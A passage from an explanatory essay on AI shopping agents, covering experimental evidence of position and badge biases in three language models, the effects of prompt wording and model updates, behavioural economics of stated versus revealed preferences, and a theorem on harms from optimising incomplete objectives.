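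P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_8)].

The chance that the agent picks a product depends on the product's score relative to those of the other seven. Adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(b), where the odds are the chance that the agent picks the product divided by the chance that it doesn't.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the bonus for the top row was 1.224, which multiplies a product's odds by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. A product with a 10% chance in the bottom row has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. In the top row, with the other scores unchanged, its odds would be 0.38, a chance of about 27%.

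The columns mattered too, and in different ways for each model. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply these chances for each position:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
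| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

GPT-4.1 tends to choose products in the top left corner, while Claude Sonnet 4 chooses products there less often than chance. A shop that wanted to sell a particular lamp to GPT-4.1 would therefore put it in that corner. These position biases are harmless if the products are identical, but they hurt the user when they lead the agent to choose a worse lamp.

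The same estimates show how much more each model would let the user pay for a product with a given advantage. An advantage that adds b to a product's score offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(b / |b₁|), where |b₁| is the size of the price coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row offsets a factor of exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.13, so a product there could cost about 113% more and keep the same score. The table shows the price increase each advantage offsets.

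| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are probably the least reliable, because the experimenters kept their changes too small to transform the product range and may not have tested a change as large as a doubled price.

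The rating row corresponds to v in the flight example, since it gives the dollar value of one good thing. Given a choice between two otherwise identical lamps, one at $30 with a rating of 4.5 and one at $45 with a rating of 4.6, GPT-4.1 would buy the $45 lamp 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41%. All three models favour low prices and high ratings, as nearly any shopper would, and this preference is presumably easy to learn from text written by people. But the dollar value of a tenth of a star varies from person to person, and the models seem to have settled on different values.

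Underspecified training would explain this well, but ACES can't prove it is the cause. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same design, trained on the same data, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use their own data, raters and training methods. Some of the differences between their models may reflect the companies' deliberate choices.

### People are also biased by position

Shoppers have long favoured products near the top of a page, so an agent with a position bias isn't necessarily worse than the person it replaces. In *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University compared 7,000 search sessions from five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce a listing's chance of being inspected. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings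 in the middle.

MIT Media Lab's comparison was less favourable to the agents, finding the models far more sensitive than people to order, ratings, prices and sales cues. Both results can hold, because Wadi and Ma's finding is about which listings an agent inspects and MIT Media Lab's is about which product it chooses. Agents may look at more products than people do and then choose between them based on small cues.

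ACES has no human comparison group, but Allouah and colleagues note that the models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

### What a few more words change

Telling an agent to ignore a product's position may not remove its position bias. When Allouah and colleagues added an instruction not to be influenced by position, the position effects of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did not change significantly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction reduced the bonus for the top row from 0.659 to 0.420 but increased the bonus for the third column.

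Position effects remained when the researchers gave the agents a plain text list of the products and their details, with no images, so reading a web page by its layout isn't the cause either. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high in first place as in eighth. The "Overall Pick" tag raised a 10% chance of being chosen to between 56% and 73%, compared with 20% to 43% on the web page. Agents increasingly get product data through such direct feeds, so the format a shop chooses could affect what its customers' agents buy.

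The researchers also told the models that "the user is price sensitive", which had much more effect than the warning about position, and price came to dominate the models' choices. Under the original prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 20% for each model. With this statement, it raised them by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4, 101% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% for GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" tag lost nearly all its influence on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

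For some users this would be a great improvement, because their agent now follows their own priority instead of the shop's endorsement. But the sentence saying that the user was price sensitive also left the models further apart on price, because it didn't specify how much price mattered. GPT-4.1 had treated a rating 0.1 higher as worth a price about 64% higher. With the sentence added, that fell to about 5%. Someone who only meant "nothing fancy" would probably not want so large a change. An agent could ask what the user meant instead of assuming, though that would interrupt the user.

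Sellers can also change the words an agent reads. In another ACES experiment, the researchers asked an AI system to improve the title of a leather desk pad without making up features. The new title added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. The desk pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1, about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all products and models, one such rewrite produced a significant gain about a quarter of the time.

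### How a model update changes the choice

A user who stays with one agent can still get new defaults when the provider updates the model. Allouah and colleagues could observe this because Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash while they were working on the paper. They reran part of the experiment with the same products, prices and prompt.

The most frequently chosen office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most frequently chosen toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The shares of the Fitbit Versa and a Kenmore washing machine each fell by about 25 percentage points. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, with a top-row coefficient of −0.071, but the finished version favoured the top row, with a coefficient of 0.586, so a product's odds of being chosen were about 1.8 times as high there.

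Choices can also change under a single model name. The researchers repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed, but the top-row coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

Neither case is distribution shift as the last section defined it. The shopper, the products and the request stayed the same, and only the agent's way of deciding unstated details changed. A company that monitors its agent's inputs would therefore see nothing unusual. It could catch the difference by giving the old and new models the same vague requests and comparing what they buy. An ordinary accuracy test might well miss it, since both models could pass every test that has a right answer. Users would find it even harder to notice, because people rarely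 repeat an order for something like a lamp.

### Vague goals and costly details

Some defaults concern how much information an agent gathers before it chooses. In another experiment, Wadi and Ma had eight language models buy coffee in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where an agent has to request each product detail separately. They varied how clearly the goal asked for the lowest price per unit of weight and whether each request cost a simulated $10. The figures below are the average share of sessions in which the agent picked the coffee with the lowest unit price (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*).

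| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The vague wording lowered scores by only 5 points when looking was free, but by 54 when it was expensive. In the vague, expensive condition, the models often skipped the package weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. They also often skipped the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. Because that separation is artificial, the researchers repeated part of the test with the price in one field, and models still sometimes skipped the weight.

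Learning the weight of a bag of coffee cost $10, which was usually more than the better bag could save, so an agent that treated the charge as the user's money had good reason not to look. This makes the 29% less bad than it looks. When the goal was specific, the charge was the same, but the user had made clear what the agent needed to find out, and most agents paid.

Real agents face no $10 charge for reading a label, but each page they open takes time and computing power, and the provider may bear much of that expense. A vague request gives the agent more room to stop early, and the user sees a plausible bag of coffee either way. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that, even without an artificial charge, agents given no values or preferences took fewer steps than agents given some. They leaned towards cheaper products and treated discounts, star ratings and bestseller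 badges as reasons to buy. When price information was unclear or missing, they often relied on ratings.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that agents sometimes use too many resources to get information and at other times ignore information they already have. So a developer can't fix the problem just by making agents more thorough. How much information an agent should gather depends on how much the details matter to the user, which a vague request doesn't convey.

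### When many users share a default

One person's odd choice of coffee has no effect on the coffee market, but a default that millions of agents share might. Hadfield and Koh separate two distortions that arise when an agent's choices differ from what people want. First, at given prices, the user ends up with a worse basket of goods. Second, prices stop reflecting how much people want different goods, so producers get the wrong signals about what to make. Prices stay accurate when buyers are small and errors are independent and unbiased, but each user still gets the worse basket.

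Suppose 10,000 households each want four bags of coffee a month, and each household's agent orders either three or five, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, total orders will typically differ from the desired 40,000 by about 100 bags (the square root of 10,000), or 0.25%. Coffee sellers would hardly notice, and prices would stay about right, even though every household would have the wrong amount of coffee.

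Now suppose that the agents run on related models, so that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1. The typical deviation becomes

√(10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.1) ≈ 3,160 bags,

or 7.9% of what people want. With independent errors, a bigger market would make the percentage smaller. With correlated errors it stays close to 7.9% however many households join, because the shared part of the error grows as fast as the market. And if the errors lean one way, independence doesn't help. Agents that order five bags with probability 0.6 and three with probability 0.4 will buy about 5% too much coffee on average in a market of any size.

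The ACES results suggest that differences between models offer some protection against purchases concentrating on one product. If Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each served a third of the shoppers who stated no requirements, the Fitbit Inspire would get about 32% of their purchases, compared with 45% if Claude Sonnet 4 served them all. That protection weakens when one agent dominates, as Muse did in Forter's data for late November. If most Muse users leave the same preferences unstated, one company's defaults replace those preferences in about half of all agent orders, and an update could shift all those orders at once.

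Using several models doesn't help when they share the same preferences. All three models penalised sponsored products and strongly favoured those tagged "Overall Pick". A shop that awards the tag could shift a large share of agent purchases, whichever agents its customers use. Prices would then mislead producers if the tag went to products that people wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

Shared errors can even benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Dai and Koh (2024) in which gaps between agents' choices and people's preferences lower market prices, and consumers can be better off overall despite the mistakes. This could happen, for example, if agents react more strongly to price than their users would. In the textbook case of a single seller whose sales fall by e% when its price rises by 1%, the most profitable price is e / (e − 1) times the cost of making one more unit. For a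 product with a small market share, the ACES price coefficients are rough estimates of e. On that basis, a product that costs $10 to make would sell for about $26 to buyers like Claude Sonnet 4 (e = 1.62) and about $18 to buyers like Gemini 2.5 Flash (e = 2.19).

Real sellers have competitors, so the actual gap would probably be smaller. The gain would also vary by user. Someone who cares mostly about price would get a cheaper product and lose nothing, but someone who would gladly have paid $26 for something sturdier, and never said so, would save $8 and might get a lamp that breaks.

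## Why what people say, what they choose and what they want come apart

If a shopper would have paid for a sturdier lamp but never said so, the agent has to guess. Asking more questions or studying the shopper's past purchases more closely would reduce the guessing, but what people say often differs from what they buy, and sometimes neither matches what they would want after thinking it over.

### Preferences that form during the choice

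People form some preferences only when they have to choose, and the form of the choice affects what they prefer. The classic evidence is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), in which 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. The students later priced each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

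Suppose a person chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $50, but then says the first bet is worth $9 to them and the second is worth $14. If the person already held the second bet, an agent that acted on all of these answers could swap it for the first, sell that for $9, and buy the second back for $14. The person would end up with the same bet and $5 less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people arrive at each answer. To price a bet, people start from the prize and adjust downward, so the prize has the most influence on the price. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. In eye-tracking studies, people look more at the amounts when they price bets and more at the probabilities when they choose, which fits this account. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found that patrons of a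 Las Vegas casino showed the same reversals as students.

A consumer agent could face this problem at an online auction. Its user likes two used cameras, a common model from a reliable seller and a rare one that may be faulty. The user picks the common model when the agent asks which one they want, but gives a higher figure for the rare one when asked for their maximum bid on each. The agent has understood both answers correctly, but the user may not have ranked the cameras before being asked.

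In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest modelling such decisions in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value that matters to them, such as reliability or picture quality, then weighs those values against each other, and finally decides. Preferences result from the weighing, so they can change when something draws the person's attention to a particular value, and sometimes the weighing doesn't settle which option they prefer.

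### Answers that cost nothing

People also overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, a tendency economists call hypothetical bias. A user might tell an agent that they would spend $12 extra on a phone case made from recycled plastic, then refuse to pay $5 extra at checkout.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, report a widespread belief that people overstate how much they value things by a factor of two or three. Pooled results are similar, with an average factor of about three across 29 experiments and about two across 87 studies. Both collections include studies of public goods such as nature reserves, for which the bias is larger than for things people buy for themselves.

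*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combines 115 comparisons of hypothetical and real willingness to pay from 77 studies. It tests a common assumption in market research, that inferring what people would pay from their choices among products at different prices is more accurate than asking them directly. The indirect methods were less accurate, overstating real valuations by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, according to *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute, IfM. If direct questions produced a figure of $115 for headphones that people would really buy for $100, indirect methods would produce about $125. So an agent that learns a new user's tastes by showing them pairs of imaginary products may not do better than one that just asks for a price.

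An instruction to an agent that can pay is less hypothetical than a survey answer, because the user knows the agent will spend their money. The bias is probably a bigger problem for preferences that a user states while setting up the agent, months before any purchase depends on them.

Some of these answers also reflect a wish to look good. A user may say they prefer secondhand clothes from local shops but regularly buy new ones from the cheapest chain. This wish could help explain why the bias is larger for public goods, since someone who promises $50 for a nature reserve looks generous without paying anything. But the larger bias is only weak evidence of this, because most people have also never had to put a price on a nature reserve. It is also unclear how much people try to impress software, though a user who types a strict diet plan into an agent on New Year's Day may be trying to impress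 themselves.

### The timing and wording of a choice

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right away. Economists often model it by multiplying everything after today by a factor below 1. Take a factor of 0.6 and a box of doughnuts that brings 10 points of pleasure when eaten and 14 points of discomfort and regret the next day. For someone who orders it for delivery in fifteen minutes, the doughnuts are worth

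10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6,

so they buy. For someone who orders groceries for next Tuesday, both the pleasure and the regret lie in the future, and the value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 14 = −2.4,

so they don't. The same person with the same tastes will have doughnuts in one part of their record and none in another.

In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman, people tended to pick more serious films for a later date than for the same evening. In a related experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even though the snack would arrive at the same time. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe the snack experiment and explain that hunger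 makes people imagine future hunger more vividly. This isn't present bias, since nobody got a snack that day. Ordering ahead therefore gives only partial protection, because a user who plans next week's meals just before dinner is still choosing while hungry.

The wording of a choice can matter as much as the timing. Infante and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. One explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

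An agent's questions can have this effect. At the end of a free trial, "Shall I cancel your music subscription?" prompts the user to think about losing the service, while "Shall I sign you up for $11 a month?" prompts thoughts of gaining it. The agent can't solve this with neutral wording, because nobody knows whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the distorted figure.

### Why people may consume more of what they value less

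When people act on impulse, even years of data on their choices can mislead an observer about what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

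Their model describes someone going through posts or videos online. It divides the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's judgement as what the user really wants. After each video, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. The videos it wants are worth v each on average, but every video also uses time worth W. After each video the impulsive self takes over with probability p and starts the next one, whether or not the thoughtful self has had enough. If the user visits the site at all, then on average

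videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of videos the user wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number they watch after they have had enough. Each of those extra videos gives the user nothing and leaves them worse off by W. The table shows three cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | Watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
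| No impulsive pull (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Strong impulsive pull (p = 0.8, q = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Longer-lasting interest (p = 0, q = 0.89) | 9 | 9 |

The user watches almost twice as many videos when they have a strong pull as when they have none, but gets a fifth of the value. A company that sees only the number watched can't distinguish this case from the one with longer-lasting interest, in which the user is much better off. If the company keeps increasing the pull, viewing peaks at 10 videos, exactly where the net value reaches zero. Beyond that point the thoughtful self decides not to visit the site at all, and the company sees its most engaged user suddenly quit.

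Some pull can be harmless or even good. Suppose more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 towards 1. The net value then grows from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9, when the user watches more than 14 videos. An agent that removed everything tempting would therefore also make this user worse off.

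Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from a mistaken inference. They point out that a browser plug-in working for the user would make the same mistake if it had only engagement data. A consumer agent that restocks whatever runs out fastest could make much the same mistake. Choice data are safer when no option is very tempting and all have about the same value, as with printer paper.

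As a remedy, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a little data of another kind, for example by asking users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the middle row of the table, the user wanted 5 videos and watched 9, and the gap of 4 implies a p of 0.8. But this method relies again on stated preferences, with the biases already described. It also assumes, as the model does, that the thoughtful self is right.

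### Preferences and mistakes that look alike

No amount of behavioural data could confirm that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a person's preferences, R, and a decision process, D, which includes all of the person's biases:

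D(R) = behaviour.

An observer sees only the behaviour, which is the right side of the equation. For any behaviour and any preferences R, some D makes the equation true, because D can be a process that produces that behaviour whatever the preferences are. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation doesn't help identify R.

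A user opens a grocery app with ice cream and yoghurt on its front page and buys the ice cream. The points in the table represent how much the user values each product.

| | Loves ice cream | Gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ice cream | 5 | 3 |
| Value of yoghurt | 3 | 5 |
| Mistake | Overlooks anything not on the front page | Adds 4 points to any treat on the front page |
| Ice cream on the front page | Buys ice cream (5 against 3) | Buys ice cream (7 against 5) |
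| Ice cream on a later page | Buys yoghurt (overlooks ice cream) | Buys yoghurt (5 against 3) |

Both explanations predict that the user will buy ice cream when it is on the shop's front page and yoghurt when it isn't, so moving the ice cream doesn't show which one is correct. But an agent that believes the user loves ice cream should remind them that it is available, while one that believes they give in to temptation should keep the ice cream out of sight.

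Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that they want nothing and just act as they do, or that they want precisely whatever they do and never make a mistake. A realistic account of human biases needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. And for any realistic explanation, there is another about as complex in which the person wants the exact opposite and systematically fails to get it.

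People still judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which preferences are plausible and what counts as a roughly sensible decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. If so, an agent should give more weight to choices the user thought about for longer. The assumption rules out the idea that someone wants the opposite of everything they buy. In the ice cream case, it also gives the agent a reason to consider how quickly the user put the tub in the basket, though a quick purchase could still be a habit that serves the user well.

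Asking users what they want also doesn't fully settle the question. A remark like "I wish I'd bought the yoghurt" is more behaviour for the agent to interpret, and to do that it needs an assumption about when such remarks are sincere and well considered. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

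### The case for serving true preferences

One way to handle all these gaps is for the agent to serve the user's true preferences and correct for everything else. This works only if people have a stable ranking of their options, an observer can identify departures from it as mistakes, and the ranking is the right thing for the agent to follow.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones. Actual preferences appear in what a person says and does, while informed preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant information. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a pushchair that the maker recalled this morning. The user's actual preference is for that pushchair, but their informed preference is for a safe one. Hardly anyone would object if the agent mentioned the recall before ordering.

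Even Infante and colleagues, who criticize the idea, accept it in some cases. They mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to find the cheapest. We can safely assume that these consumers want to pay less, so an agent can switch them to a cheaper tariff just by comparing prices, without a theory of their minds.

### Do people have a stable ranking?

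Infante and colleagues argue that many choices are unlike choosing an energy tariff. They imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake in reasoning by following his inclination and taking whichever is at the front. So even if an agent could remove every error from Joe's thinking, Joe's choice might still depend on the display.

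If a fully rational person ranks everything, as a defender could insist, SuperReasoner would have to make up any missing rankings, arbitrarily if necessary. An agent can't discover an imaginary person's arbitrary choice, and it isn't obvious why Joe should have to live by it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people's rankings have gaps, because some values are too different to trade off against each other. But they make an exception for narrow decisions, such as buying groceries or planning travel. People usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort in these decisions, so a single ranking can be a reasonable model. Most of what consumer agents do today is of this kind, though a single ranking probably doesn't fit every grocery decision, such as whether to buy cake or fruit.

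### Can an observer identify the mistakes?

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a way to work with an incomplete ranking. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a user buys ice cream in some weeks and yoghurt in others, depending on the front page, but never buys kale crisps when either is available. An agent could rank ice cream and yoghurt above kale crisps, but not against each other.

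This criterion never overrules a choice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends it on the ground that it requires no unverifiable assumptions about a person's underlying aims. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't undermine it, because the criterion doesn't try to separate preferences from mistakes. But it often gives no answer when a user's behaviour is inconsistent, which is when an agent most needs guidance.

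To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside suspect choices, such as those made when the person couldn't properly take in the relevant information. It is easy to justify excluding a purchase from a page that hid a delivery fee, but much harder to justify excluding a late-night purchase of ice cream. One analyst might discard the ice cream purchase because the user was tired and hungry, while another might discard the daytime purchase of yoghurt because the user was feeling guilty. The purchases fit either decision, so discarding data brings back the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

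Infante and colleagues object more broadly that attempts to correct people's choices assume a perfectly rational person inside each human being, trapped in a shell of psychology. They argue that no psychological theory supports this assumption. In particular, slow and reflective thinking may not produce consistent preferences of its own. That counts against dividing the user as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does, though Infante and colleagues accept that a similar division may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

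Defenders have replied that their view never depended on an inner person. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the targets of the criticism, objected that his view differs from that of the behavioural economists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the economists' approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person arrived at them. On this account, an agent that corrects a user's choices is looking for a coherent version of what the user already thinks.

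This makes the project less mysterious, but there is usually more than one way to make conflicting attitudes coherent. The mug owner could lower the higher valuation to $3.12 or raise the lower one to $7.12. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and traces the main disagreement to a choice between two principles. One is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on how the options are displayed, and the other is that the person's own choices should determine what is good for them. When the display changes what the person chooses, an agent has to give up one of these principles.

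### Should an agent follow the ranking?

Even if a user had a stable ranking and an agent could find it, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object to making it the agent's long-term goal, because preferences change over time. Some changes come from learning, and Harsanyi's informed preferences can account for those. Others come from drift, from a deliberate decision to live differently, or from adaptation to an addictive environment. The later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones, so the agent can't choose between them by asking which the user would hold with more information.

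The agent can also change the user's preferences itself. If it keeps suggesting the same snacks until the user comes to like them, it will satisfy the user's preferences very well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish such a system from one that respects the user's agency. Having the agent follow the preferences the user would have had without its influence may not solve this, because almost everything it shows the user has some influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

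They propose instead training the agent to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. It acknowledges when a choice is hard and helps the person make it without pretending to know the answer. It can put the person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them.

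Most people would like such an assistant, but the description leaves much undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance, and they expect developers to train agents on people's judgements of it. Those people will disagree about when an assistant should question a purchase, and the agent will learn some average of their views. The proposal changes how the agent acts while it is uncertain, but the agent must still learn what each user prefers, so all the earlier difficulties remain.

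Infante and colleagues suggest two more modest alternatives. One is to make inconsistent preferences consistent because a decision requires it, without claiming to have found the person's true preferences. A doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient might do this with the patient's conflicting survey answers. The other is to respect people's choices without looking for the preferences behind them. People who know their choices depend on context, they write, may still want their agents to respect those choices. They have citizens and public officials in mind, but the point applies at least as well to software that someone has chosen to shop for them.

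### The dieter who buys ice cream

In January a user tells their grocery agent that they are dieting, but they then buy a tub of ice cream every Friday. One Friday they type "the usual, please". None of these authors discusses such a case, but their views imply that the agent should buy different groceries.

An agent that follows the stated preference doesn't order the ice cream, while one that follows revealed preference orders a tub, and perhaps a second if the first keeps running out by Sunday.

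Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the agent would treat the regular purchases as unreliable evidence of what the user wants, since people can buy a lot of something they hardly value. It would need to find out how much ice cream the user had meant to eat. Until then, it might stop reordering automatically, so that the user had to decide each week whether to buy more.

On Harsanyi's view, much depends on what the user knows. If they wrongly believe that the brand is low in sugar, the agent should correct the mistake or find a brand that is. If they know what is in the tub and buy it anyway, more information won't help.

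Bernheim and Rangel's criterion uses only choices. If the user has never chosen an alternative over ice cream, ice cream ranks highest and the agent adds it to the basket, whatever the user said in January. The agent could leave it out only if it had reason to treat the Friday purchases as suspect.

An agent that followed Infante and colleagues' second alternative would keep ice cream easy to buy and wouldn't hide it for the user's own good. The user may know that they are strict in January and relaxed on Fridays, and may want an agent that accommodates both.

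An assistant that is good in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense would take the diet seriously as something the user values, without assuming that it rules out ice cream. It would probably ask once whether to keep the Friday tub, and then respect the answer.

Asking that question might also reveal that there was never a conflict. The ice cream may be for the user's daughter, or the diet may allow one treat a week. On all of these views, the agent should then put it in the basket, but neither fact appears in the instruction or the record.

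## What goes wrong when an agent optimises an incomplete instruction

A grocery agent can't guess that the Friday ice cream is for the user's daughter. A dislike of long layovers is much easier to guess, but an agent that takes "cheapest" literally still ignores it. Suppose the traveller flying from Melbourne to Washington would pay $30 to avoid an hour of layover. For them, the full cost of a flight is then the fare plus $30 per layover hour.

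| Flight | Fare | Layover | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,450 | 3 hours | $1,540 |
| B | $1,390 | 26 hours | $2,170 |
| C | $1,380 | 40 hours | $2,580 |

An agent that goes by fare alone picks B over A. B saves $60 but adds 23 hours of waiting, which the traveller would pay $690 to avoid. If the agent searches more thoroughly and finds C, it saves another $10 but adds another 14 hours, leaving the traveller a further $410 worse off. C is better than B only for someone who would pay less than 72 cents to avoid an hour in an airport.

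The longer search does harm because airlines tend to charge less for inconvenient flights. If fares and layovers were unrelated, the cheapest of 500 flights would have no worse a layover, on average, than any other, and more searching would only save money.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that leave something out. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model makes four assumptions:

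- The person's utility, U, increases with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state of the world, s, is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum, b.
- The machine's objective increases with each of the J attributes and ignores the rest, and the machine keeps improving it as far as the constraint allows.

The first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could score higher by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

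That may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, whatever the machine's objective omits. Without the condition, this harm is not guaranteed for at least some incomplete objectives.

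Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but includes only the first two in the objective. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts out diverse and pleasant but earns little.

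| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the machine gives up some diversity, which is plentiful, for revenue, which is scarce. Utility then falls below its starting point while the machine's objective keeps improving. A designer who checked the feed only partway through would have thought it was working well.

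A shopping agent has less power than this machine because it can only choose from what sellers offer. It can't lengthen a layover, so the worst it can do is pick the worst flight on sale. But sellers can add worse options. If many agents sort by fare alone, an airline has a reason to offer an even cheaper ticket with a 50-hour layover.

### When optimising does no harm

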